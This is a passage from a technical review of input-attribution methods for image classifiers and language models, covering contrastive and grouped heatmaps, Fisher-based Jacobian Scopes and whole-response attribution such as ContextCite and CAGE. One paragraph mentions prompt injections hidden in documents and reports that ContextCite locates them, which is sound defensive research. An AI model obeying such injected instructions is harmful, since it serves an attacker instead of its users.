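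The new layer may also make the explanation less faithful, because it learns to read number from the final hidden state and may use information that the original output layer ignores. Ding and Koehn give an example in which a smaller transformer correctly predicts a singular verb, but all three methods give the highest score to a singular noun that isn't the subject. The model may have relied on that noun, or only the new layer may have. Summing the original probabilities avoids this ambiguity because it adds nothing to the model. None of these studies applies the chain-rule split to a language model's full vocabulary and attributes both terms to the words of a prompt.

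### Contrastive Whole-Output Explanation

The two-step approach has been tested most thoroughly on images. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called Contrastive Whole-Output Explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier gives a photograph five possible labels: cello (84%), acoustic guitar (8%), banjo (4%), violin (2%) and electric guitar (1%). Separate heatmaps for cello and violin highlight the same instrument, so they don't explain the choice between the two labels.

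The method forms groups from labels that the classifier tends to confuse. Xie and colleagues ran the classifier on the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and listed the top labels for each image. They used a technique for finding topics in documents to group labels that often appeared in the same list. For the photograph, this puts the cello with the violin, and the banjo with the two guitars.

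The first stage compares groups. It computes a heatmap for the group's summed probability or for its logit $z_G$, subtracts the heatmap for the other groups, and keeps only the positive part. This shows evidence for the cello and violin on the right of the picture and for the guitars and banjo on the left. The second stage repeats the subtraction within each group, using only the region found in the first stage. The large lower body of the instrument favours "cello" over "violin", while the middle of the strings favours "violin".

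To test faithfulness, Xie and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels for a label and tracked the label's probability, multiplied by 1 minus the probability of the other labels in its group. If a map is faithful, this product should fall quickly. On 10,000 images, with each of two networks and two attribution methods, the average area under the curve was 11–20% smaller for the two-stage maps than for maps that contrasted each label with all the other top labels. The comparison favours the two-stage maps, though, because it measures the contrast within a group, which is what the second stage explains.

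They also asked 120 people to match pairs of heatmaps with the right labels. Half were postgraduates in a machine-learning course, and half were first-year undergraduates who had never trained such models. Each person saw only one kind of heatmap.

| Heatmaps | Postgraduates | First-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Each label separately | 45% | 40% |
| Each label against all other top labels | 57% | 51% |
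| Two-stage | 83% | 75% |

These gains are far larger than the 1.5 percentage points in Yin and Neubig's test with human readers, but the study doesn't show that grouping caused them. Its one-stage maps came from an earlier method that multiplies heatmaps instead of subtracting them, and that method did worse in the deletion tests than one-stage subtraction. Xie and colleagues left out one-stage subtraction partly because it is identical to the two-stage method when all the top labels belong to one group. For those images, the improvement must come from how the labels are contrasted, since there is only one group. The task is also easier with any pair of maps that look different, and people can match "ambulance" to a highlighted red cross without learning whether the classifier used it.

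### Who defines the groups

An analyst can define groups by grammar or meaning, or derive them from the model's behaviour, and the resulting groups can be very different. ImageNet's labels come with a hierarchy based on WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, in which screwdrivers and syringes are far apart. Xie and colleagues put them close together because the classifier confuses them. They also group computer mice with keyboards, which look nothing alike but often appear in the same picture.

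Groups that make sense to people may not reflect how a model distinguishes between classes. Noé and colleagues point out that a classifier of handwritten digits recognises shapes, so comparing odd with even numbers would not be meaningful to it, because the shape of a 7 has nothing to do with its being odd. They clustered the digits by the classifier's predictions instead, which led to comparisons such as 0 with 6, and 1 with 7 and 8.

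People may not understand or trust groups that are chosen automatically. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) explains a classifier's choice by ruling out groups of classes one step at a time. A medical model's explanation might first cover why it favoured viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it chose flu over other viral diseases. If there are no natural groups, the method looks for the split that the evidence supports most strongly, with a penalty for very uneven splits. Halving the classes each time takes about 16 steps for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but 16 attribution maps per token is still a lot to read.

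Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried the method with 10 machine-learning practitioners and a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven of the 10 correctly answered questions about why the model had rejected certain categories, but some of the more experienced participants were wary of the automatic splits. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of dividing the classes would produce different explanations.

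The toy example shows how much the division can matter. The table gives the erasure scores for three ways of choosing the first group.

| First group | Step | from | dog | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "barking", "crying", "walking" | Choosing the group | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Choosing "barking" within it | 0 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| "barking", "bark" | Choosing the group | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| | Choosing "barking" within it | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
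| "barking", "crying" | Choosing the group | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| | Choosing "barking" within it | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

All three splits add up exactly to the same ordinary map. The third is still bad, because its first step mixes the verb's ending with the difference between barking and walking. So we can't determine whether the groups are sensible by checking that the scores add up.

The first two splits involve the same two choices in a different order, but they give different results for "from". When we choose the action first, "from" counts slightly against barking because the toy vocabulary contains "bark" but not "cry" or "walk". Erasing "from" makes bare verbs more likely, and "bark" is the only one available. If we add "cry" and "walk" with matching scores, "from" affects only the ending and the order no longer matters. Real vocabularies also lack some verb forms as single tokens. In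 Pythia's, for example, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" is two.

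## Attributing the whole probability distribution

Attribution with contrasts or groups requires someone to choose the alternatives. Another remedy scores each input token by how much it changes the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so it needs neither a target nor a foil.

Erasure can do this directly. We run the model with and without a word and compare the two distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

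$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_w p_w \log \frac{p_w}{p'_w}$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution and $p'$ is the distribution without the word. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the average of the log-probability erasure scores for all possible targets, weighted by their original probabilities.

Suppose we reduce the toy vocabulary to "barking", "crying" and "bark". "Stop" adds 1 to all three logits, so we can ignore it. The probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Erasing "from" gives a divergence of 0.55, and erasing "dog" gives 0.32.

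Gradient methods can't use the KL divergence this way, because its gradient at the original input is always zero. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in *Jacobian Scopes* (last revised October 2026).

### One backward pass along a chosen direction

Their methods start from the Jacobian, a table of how fast each entry of the final hidden state $h$ changes as one nudges each entry of an input token's embedding:

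$$J_i = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}$$

If both vectors have 2,000 entries, each input token's Jacobian has 4 million, and computing it takes 2,000 backward passes. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing one direction $v$ in the space of hidden states and measuring only movement along it:

$$S_i = \lVert v^\top J_i \rVert_2$$

A token's score is the length of the gradient of a single number, $v \cdot h$, with respect to the token's embedding, so one backward pass gives the scores of all the input tokens. The score is the most that a small change to the embedding can move $h$ along $v$, per unit of change. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

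| Method | Direction $v$ | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The target's unembedding vector | The target's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which moving $h$ changes the probabilities fastest | The whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | $h$ divided by its own length | The model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is the ordinary gradient norm with a different measure of length, so it has the usual problem of mixing decisions. If $v$ were the difference between two unembedding vectors, the score would be a contrastive gradient norm. Only the other two methods need no target.

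### Why the first-order change is zero

A small change to the input changes the log-probability of each token by some amount $\delta \log p_w$. To first order, the KL divergence is

$$-\sum_w p_w\, \delta \log p_w = -\sum_w \delta p_w = 0$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1, so whatever some tokens gain, others lose. The same result follows from the divergence never being negative. It is at its minimum when nothing has changed, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. A plain gradient heatmap of the divergence would therefore be blank.

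The second-order term is the first one that differs between input tokens. For a small change $\delta$ to the hidden state,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F\, \delta, \qquad F = \sum_w p_w (u_w - \bar u)(u_w - \bar u)^\top$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by probability. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and $\delta^\top F\, \delta$ is the variance of the changes in the logits. A change that raises all logits equally has no variance, so arbitrary shifts of the logits have no effect on it.

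### A Fisher matrix for three tokens

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, one for the "-ing" ending and one for things dogs do. The unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "barking", (1, 0) for "crying" and (0, 1) for "bark". "From" adds 4 to the first entry and "dog" adds 2 to the second, so $h$ is (4, 2). The logits are 6, 4 and 2, which give the same probabilities as before, and the matrix is

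$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.016 & -0.002 \\ -0.002 & 0.104 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first diagonal entry is small because the model assigns almost all the probability to one ending. The second is larger because "crying" still has a probability of 12%. Reducing the second entry of $h$ by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.0005. Reducing it by 0.2 gives about 0.0022, roughly four times as much, as expected for a second-order effect.

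Fisher Scope uses the leading eigenvector of $F$, the direction in which a step of a given length increases the divergence most. In this example, the eigenvector is (−0.02, 1.00), which lies almost entirely along the action coordinate.

To compare the methods, we treat each word's embedding as a single number that the model multiplies by 4 for "from" and by 2 for "dog". The Jacobians are then (4, 0) and (0, 2). Scores can be compared only within a row, because different rows have different units.

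| Score | from | dog |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence after erasing the word | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Semantic Scope for "barking" | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Fisher Scope | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| Whole Fisher matrix, $J_i^\top F J_i$ | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Temperature Scope | 3.58 | 0.89 |

Erasing "from" changes the distribution more than erasing "dog", but the two Fisher rows have the opposite order. The log-probability scores differed in the same way, because erasing "from" makes "bark" plausible again, while a small change to "from" doesn't.

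Fisher Scope almost eliminates "from" because it keeps only the leading direction. For Llama-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the matrix's total sensitivity on average, and the top ten accounted for about 65%. But using 256 directions instead of one took 256 backward passes and improved performance on an ablation test only slightly.

### Translating Dante and continuing a series of numbers

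Liu and colleagues recommend Fisher Scope for text with several acceptable continuations, such as a translation, where it makes sense to look for the evidence behind all of them. When they applied it to a passage from Dante's *Inferno*, they found that the model sometimes relied on single words of the original and sometimes on whole phrases. In a simpler translation, each predicted word depended mainly on its direct counterpart. Like Yin and Neubig's examples, these are hand-picked.

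They recommend Temperature Scope for predicting numbers. In one experiment, Llama-3.2 continued a series from the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere. Llama-3.2 spread its probability in a bell shape over about 20 number tokens. The correct token was "84", but an attribution map for "84" alone was misleading because it left out the evidence for the neighbouring numbers. Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches of the series that resembled the most recent one.

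The same method revealed a mistake on a random walk, where past steps give no information about the next one. The model relied on chance resemblances, such as a drop around position 100 that looked like the drop at the end of the series.

Fisher Scope gave weaker scores to early numbers in the Lorenz series. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the method covers the entire vocabulary, including tokens that aren't numbers. This explanation is only partly convincing, since the Fisher matrix weights tokens by their probability, so improbable tokens should count for little unless their unembedding vectors are very different from those of the numbers.

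Temperature Scope works because each logit is the length of $h$ times a factor that depends only on the direction of $h$. Making $h$ longer spreads the logits apart, which lowers the entropy of the distribution. If the probabilities form a bell curve over the numbers, the length of $h$ also determines the curve's width.

But an input token can change the direction of $h$ as well as its length, and Temperature Scope measures only the change in length. In the toy example, it scores "from" four times as high as "dog". If we compute the gradient of the entropy itself, "from" gets 0.24 and "dog" gets 0.40. So Temperature Scope's scores don't generally show which tokens make the model more certain.

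### The ablation tests

To test whether the scores are faithful, Liu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from a prompt and measured the effect on the correct next word. They used two datasets with 1,000 passages each. LAMBADA consists of stories whose last word is hard to predict without reading the whole passage. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks with English translations, and the target was the final token of the last English word.

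They replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded the change in the target's log-probability. They combined the three changes into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). A more negative AOPC means that removing the tokens a method ranked highest lowered the log-probability more. They removed the same number of tokens for every method, which avoids the bias that Huang and Chan found in random masking.

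The tests covered six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The table shows four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Llama-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
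| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

For each combination, the best Scope was compared with the better of the two established methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The Scope was significantly better in 10 of the 12. The other two were both on translation, where the result was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Integrated Gradients was better for Gemma-3 4B.

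The best Scope was always Fisher or Temperature, neither of which uses the target. Most of the gains were small. The significant ones ranged from 0.029 to 0.162, whereas every method in the first column beat random by at least 0.9. The single loss was 0.145, nearly as large as the biggest gain.

Some details favour the new methods. Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes and the best of two established methods using the same results they then tested, which gives the Scopes an extra chance to come out ahead. They also ran Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, the fewest its inventors recommend. More steps might not help much, though, because the path starts at an empty input, and Liu and colleagues found that the gradients near this point were large and concentrated on the first few tokens.

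Gradient times input did well here, although it was close to random in several earlier tests. Liu and colleagues used the length of the entry-by-entry product of gradient and embedding, so positive and negative entries couldn't cancel out. This may explain much of the difference.

They repeated the tests with padding tokens instead of zeros. A Scope now had the best or joint best average in all 12 cases, including the one it had lost. But on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, every method except random scored −0.80 or −0.81, so their results were nearly indistinguishable. A Scope's earlier loss therefore seems to depend on how the tokens are removed, and the size of some of its gains may too.

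### How a method without a target finds the target's evidence

It seems odd that methods that ignore the target do so well on a test that measures the target's probability. Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope offer the clearest comparison because they differ only in the direction $v$. Fisher Scope had the better average in all 12 combinations, by 0.01 to 0.14.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are the same ones that the model's likely predictions depend on. The mathematics supports this. If we use the whole Fisher matrix instead of only its leading direction, an input token's score is

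$$\sum_w p_w \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log p_w \rVert^2 = \sum_{v<w} p_v p_w \lVert \nabla_{x_i} (z_v - z_w) \rVert^2$$

where the second sum includes each pair of tokens once. The left side averages the squared gradient norms of all possible targets' log-probabilities, so the evidence for any likely target is already included. The right side adds up the squared contrasts between all pairs of tokens. If the model is choosing between only two tokens, there is one pair, and the method ranks the input tokens exactly as the contrastive gradient norm does.

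The result is also less surprising given the targeted methods it was compared with. All three attribute the target's logit, but the test measures the target's log-probability, which also depends on the rivals' logits. Fisher Scope's advantage may therefore come from taking the rivals into account rather than from ignoring the target. A fairer baseline would be the gradient norm of the target's log-probability, which takes just as little computation. Without that comparison, the tests show that Fisher Scope is better than attributing a logit, but not that naming a target is unnecessary.

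### Earlier methods that compare whole distributions

Liu and colleagues describe Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope as, to their knowledge, the first methods that natively attribute the full distribution. They make this claim while discussing gradient-based methods. It would be wrong for attribution in general, because methods that alter the input can use the KL divergence directly and did so years earlier.

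Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, describe several such methods for classifiers. One of them, SHAP-KL, uses Shapley values, which score an input feature by its average effect when added to every possible subset of the other features. The value of a subset $S$ is

$$v(S) = -\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_S)\big)$$

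where $Y$ is the output, $x$ the full input and $x_S$ the part of it in the subset. The scores add up to the divergence between the prediction from the full input and the prediction from no input at all.

Watson and colleagues add a version for entropy and explain why it is needed. Suppose one input determines the average of an outcome and another determines only how widely it varies. A standard explanation of the average gives the second input a score of zero, even though that input determines how certain the prediction can be.

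KL divergence and entropy can also give different results. If removing a word changes the probabilities of two tokens from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.83 but the entropy stays the same. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that each choice of value function corresponds to a different question. An analyst who doesn't pick a target token must therefore still decide what to explain.

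The closest precedent for generated text comes from speech recognition and translation. In *SPES*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) masked random patches of a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities, using KL divergence. They used 20,000 random masks per recording and scored each patch by the average divergence when it was masked. They used the whole distribution partly because the vocabulary has thousands of tokens instead of a few classes.

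They also tested a version that used only the change in the predicted token's probability, and its maps were less faithful on all three tasks. When they deleted the highest-scoring parts of the audio, the area under the error curve for English transcription, where higher is better, fell from 92.5 with the KL divergence to 87.4 with the single probability. The area under the translation-quality curve, where lower is better, rose from 2.3 to 4.8 for German and from 2.5 to 5.0 for Spanish. The other changes they tested also made the deletion results worse, but by much less.

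This supports Liu and colleagues' finding with a different kind of model and method. But Fucci and colleagues combined the maps of all the tokens in a sentence and measured the quality of the whole sentence, so the test doesn't show which score is better for explaining one chosen token. The comparison is also limited because the alternative score, a difference in raw probabilities, depends heavily on how probable the token was to begin with.

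In their maps of the text written so far, the token just before the predicted one again had the highest average score, followed by the marker for the start of the sentence. Attributing the whole distribution instead of a single token therefore doesn't stop the nearest token from dominating.

Other researchers soon adopted the approach. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared a model's attention weights with the KL-based maps to judge whether the weights explain the model's output. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) scores each sentence of a document by a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without that sentence.

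*Jacobian Scopes* seems to be the first work to score the tokens of a prompt using the Fisher matrix of the next-token probabilities, but related gradient methods already existed. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a software toolkit, let users attribute the entropy of the next-token distribution with gradients, though its case studies were about gender bias and factual knowledge. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) scored the pixels of an image with one backward pass, but its Fisher matrix measured sensitivity to the network's weights, and its purpose was to detect manipulated images.

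### Which decision each token influenced

A map of the whole distribution can rank the input tokens faithfully without showing what each contributed. For a given prompt, the Fisher map is the same whether the model samples "barking" or "crying", because the probabilities are the same in both cases. Its scores also have no sign, so a high score for "dog" doesn't show whether the word made "barking" more or less likely.

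Attributing the whole distribution also still mixes decisions together. In the earlier choice between four equally likely verbs, "barks", "barked", "sleeps" and "slept", suppose one input word affects only the tense and another affects only the action, with equal influence. The whole Fisher matrix gives both words the same score. As with ordinary maps, ablation tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

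In the three-token example, Fisher Scope's single direction isolated the action only because the model had already settled the ending. But if the four verbs' unembedding vectors have one entry for tense and one for action, $F$ has 0.25 in both diagonal positions and zero elsewhere. Every direction is then equally sensitive, so there is no unique leading eigenvector. A slight change in the probabilities could make Fisher Scope follow the tense, the action or a mixture of the two.

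Combining the methods may work better. A Fisher map could first identify the influential input tokens without anyone having to guess a foil, and contrasts between the most probable output tokens could then show what each of those inputs affected.

The matrix might also suggest the contrasts. An analyst could take its leading directions and list the probable tokens at either end of each, to see whether a direction separates, say, past from present. Liu and colleagues propose looking for new methods in these directions, but they haven't tested this use. One obstacle is that the eigenvectors of $F$ are always at right angles, while the directions for tense, number and meaning in a model's hidden state don't have to be.

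## Explaining a whole response instead of one token

A map of the whole distribution still covers only one step of generation. People who use a chatbot usually want to know why it gave an answer, and the answer may be hundreds of tokens long. Tan and colleagues reduced failed responses to their first wrong token, but could do this for at most 41% of the failures on any benchmark. For the rest, and for answers without a mistake, an explanation has to cover a longer stretch of text.

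### How the output space grows

A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^T$ different responses of $T$ tokens. With 50,000 tokens, about $10^{47}$ ten-token responses are possible. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, point out that this rules out methods that need a probability for every possible output, because generating text gives only a few of those probabilities.

The probability of one particular response is easy to compute, though. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it, then

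$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A transformer computes all these terms in a single run over the prompt and the finished response.

Each token the model generates becomes an input for every later token. An attribution map for the tenth generated token may therefore give its highest scores to the previous nine rather than to the prompt.

### The Attribution Contract

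Nguyen proposes that every attribution map should come with an "Attribution Contract" that states five choices that determine what the map explains. In the main example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we want to explain "noir".

| Choice | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to attribute | The log-probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning | What keeps its real value and gets no score | "Le chien est" |
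| Output | The text to explain | "noir", or the whole French sentence |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time, left to right |
| Eligible features | The inputs that can get a score | The tokens of the prompt |

If every earlier token is eligible, the highest scores go to "Le chien est", because these words help predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt is eligible, "black" gets the highest score. Another contract could explain the whole French sentence from the prompt. The process matters for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds in no fixed order. For these models, the rounds can also be the eligible features.

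Nguyen measured the effect on the 120 short factual questions used to compare logits with probabilities. The model was again OLMoE, with answers of up to 16 tokens. When every earlier token was eligible, the absolute Integrated Gradients scores divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of the attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens, which mark the turns of the conversation | 36% |
| The model's own earlier output | 29% |
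| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

Much of the template's share went to the token that marks the start of the text. The model's own output got a slightly larger share than the question, even though the answers were short. In a long chain of reasoning, the output's share would probably be much larger.

Nguyen then kept the earlier output fixed and attributed only the prompt. On average, the two rankings shared 56% of their top five prompt tokens, so about two of the five changed. This result is partly specific to Integrated Gradients, which starts from an empty input and restores all the eligible tokens together. Keeping the earlier output fixed changes the path of intermediate inputs, and so the prompt tokens' scores. Taking a plain gradient or erasing one token at a time would rank the prompt tokens the same way in both cases, because these methods score each token with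 all the others present. Integrated Gradients also had large numerical errors on this model, which may account for some of the change.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and invents a fact, and an attribution map for the invented word gives most of the score to the preceding words of the summary and little to the document. The preceding words may well have helped to predict the invented one, but the document could have led the model to write them. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a map that the document didn't cause the error.

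The map may be perfectly faithful. In Nguyen's deletion tests, the ranking of all earlier tokens beat random rankings for 91% of the target tokens. To find out which part of the document led to the invented fact, we need a map that scores only the document, with the preceding summary held fixed.

Attribution can also usefully include the model's own text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats a model's written reasoning as a source, to find out which thoughts led to the final answer.

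Even when the contract is stated, a single score can combine several kinds of evidence. "Noir" is French because of the instruction, means black because of "black", and is masculine because of "chien". A map of the prompt's tokens for the log-probability of "noir" mixes the evidence for the language with the evidence for the colour. It also leaves out the direct evidence for the gender, because "chien" isn't in the prompt. Contrasting "noir" with "blanc" (white) would isolate the evidence for the colour, so the contract still has to specify the right score.

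### What a sum of log-probabilities explains

The usual way to explain a whole response is to attribute its log-probability. With gradient times input, the map is the sum of the $T$ single-token maps, so it combines the mixed evidence from every token. Evidence can also cancel across tokens, so a word that raises the log-probability of one response token by 2 and lowers another's by 2 gets a score of zero.

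The gradient has the same form as the one for a single token. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so

$$\nabla \log p(y) = \sum_{y' \neq y} p(y')\, \nabla\big(\log p(y) - \log p(y')\big)$$

This is an average of contrasts with every other response, weighted by probability. Some of those responses give a different answer and others give the same answer in different words, so the average mixes evidence for the content with evidence for the wording. The average for "barking" similarly mixed evidence about the verb's ending with evidence about what dogs do.

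### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) attributes a response to the sentences of the documents in the prompt. The method removes a random subset of the sentences, usually about half, and measures the probability of the original response. After repeating this, typically 32 times, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response based on which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its score. Only a few sentences usually matter, so the method fits the linear model with LASSO, which sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

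The method can also explain part of a response, such as one sentence, while the text before it stays fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it this way on question answering and news summaries, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how much the log-probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi.

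The most convincing result comes from prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite gave its highest score to the injected text in over 95% of the tests. Because the cause of the response is known, the test doesn't depend on anyone's view of what the evidence should be.

ContextCite adds up evidence for many tokens, but this mixing is less of a problem than in a heatmap over words. When ContextCite removes a sentence from an article, it keeps the question and the preceding response, which determine much of the grammar. The removal therefore has little effect on the probability of "the" or of a verb ending, and a larger effect on names, numbers and facts.

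Attribution for a whole response still depends on its exact wording. If the model copies a phrase from a sentence, removing that sentence could lower the response's probability a lot, even if the model would then express the same fact differently. The usual tests don't reveal this because, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out, they measure likelihood and don't check whether the answer is still correct.

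### TextGenSHAP

Enouen and colleagues mask random sets of input tokens and let the model generate a new answer each time, rather than adding up log-probabilities. They treat the input tokens as voters who elect an answer. A token's score for an answer is the average increase in that answer's probability when the token is added to a set of others, ignoring decreases.

To save time, the method scores whole documents first, then only the sentences and words of the important ones. It also reuses answers from earlier runs as guesses, which the model can check faster than it can write a new answer. The standard calculation took 12–20 hours for one question with ten documents, and these shortcuts reduced that to about an hour. With a tenth of the samples, the time for one model fell from two hours to five minutes.

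The evaluation mainly tests whether the scores are useful. Reordering retrieved passages by their scores raised a measure of recall on Natural Questions from 84.2 to 88.5, but ranking by attention weights reached 88.4. On the MIRACL dataset, the same reordering lowered recall from 80.2 to 77.3 with the original labels, though it helped when a model supplied additional labels. These results don't show whether the scores are more faithful than simpler ones.

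Counting votes for an exact answer still combines the evidence for its content and its wording. But the masked runs also produce the answers the model gives when part of the input is missing, and these could serve as foils. Enouen and colleagues mention that they can compute contrastive scores from their stored answers without choosing the alternatives in advance.

### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace*, from October 2026, runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the change in the response's summed log-probability among the replaced tokens. The method works backwards through the network as a gradient does, but uses the slope between the two runs. For example, if an activation rises from 1 to 3 and the next one rises from 2 to 10, the slope is 4. The token scores can be positive or negative,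 and they add up exactly to the measured change.

When the network multiplies two quantities that both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. The scores can therefore depend on how the network groups its multiplications, as with AttnLRP.

The main tests used Qwen3-8B on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. Tokens with the highest attribution scores were masked step by step, and the result was the area under the curve of the response's score, where lower is better. DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 tasks. On mathematics problems, its area was 0.23, compared with 0.35 for FlashTrace, a method from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026). This comparison favours DeltaTrace because the test uses the same replacement token as DeltaTrace and measures the same response score that DeltaTrace attributes.

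FlashTrace did better than DeltaTrace on the three tasks where the model had to look up several keys at once, but not on the three where it had to find several values of one key. With eight keys, FlashTrace's area was 0.35 and DeltaTrace's was 0.43. But DeltaTrace found more of the labelled evidence on that task, 14% against 8%, so the two kinds of test gave opposite rankings.

DeltaTrace accounts for the summed log-probability more exactly, but it doesn't separate the decisions that went into the sum. The sign it gives a word shows whether the word made this response more likely overall, but not whether it affected the answer, the tone or the length.

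*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* by Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) changes how the prompt token is removed. The method divides the response's probability with the original token by the response's average probability over all possible replacements, then takes the logarithm. The average weights each replacement by how well it fits the rest of the prompt, which avoids the unnatural gaps left by erasure. But the score still measures the token's effect on the probability of the exact response as a whole.

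### Tracing influence through earlier output

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that adding up the prompt's direct effects ignores its indirect ones. A prompt sentence may lead the model to write an intermediate result, which then determines the answer. Their method, CAGE, traces the answer back to the prompt through these intermediate results.

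CAGE uses any standard method to score all the earlier tokens for each generated token. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. These numbers form a table $A$, with a row for each token and a column for each token that influenced it. The total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ contains the direct effects, $A^2$ the effects through one intermediate token, and so on.

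Suppose "noir" gets 50% of its influence from "black" and 50% from "chien", while "chien" gets 80% from "dog" and 20% from "French". Multiplying along the paths gives "black" 50% of the influence on "noir", "dog" 40% and "French" 10%. Of these three words, a map of the direct effects would show only "black".

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods and four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, working with whole sentences instead of single tokens. CAGE improved all 80 deletion results in their main tables, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on mathematics problems. The headline gain of up to 40% is also on the mathematics problems, but it comes from a different measure, which counts how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal shares of the attribution. That measure assumes the model relied on each relevant sentence about equally, so the gain is weaker evidence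 of faithfulness.

Similar methods differ in how many steps they trace influence back through the reasoning. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports that even one step improves faithfulness. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, argues that a limited number of steps leaves too much credit with the intermediate reasoning, so it adds up the influence along all paths instead.

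Tracing can correct the impression that the prompt didn't matter, but it can also carry mixed influences into later steps. In the French example, the adjective is "noir" because "chien" is masculine. Changing "dog" to "cat" would leave "noir" unchanged, since "chat" is also masculine, but changing it to "cow" would produce "noire", since "vache" is feminine. The 0.4 for "dog" doesn't distinguish these cases because CAGE multiplies the total influence at each step, regardless of which property of the intermediate word affects later words.

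CAGE also can't show evidence against a response, because it discards negative scores. And because each row adds up to 1, a token the model would have written regardless of the prompt passes on as much influence as one that depended entirely on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz argue that both rules are necessary for stable results, and report that relaxing either made the maps less faithful.

### Editing the prompt until the answer changes

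CELL, the method in *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024), works without token probabilities. It masks a few words of the prompt, has a second model fill the gaps, and generates a new response. It keeps searching until the new response differs enough from the original, as measured by a score the user chooses. One score is the likelihood that the new response contradicts the original, according to a model trained to detect contradictions. Another measures how much less helpful the new response is.

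In one example, the prompt asked about "right-wing conservatism", and the model replied that political trends are complex. Without "right-wing", it gave the opposite answer. This explanation is counterfactual, so it doesn't divide responsibility among the prompt's words.

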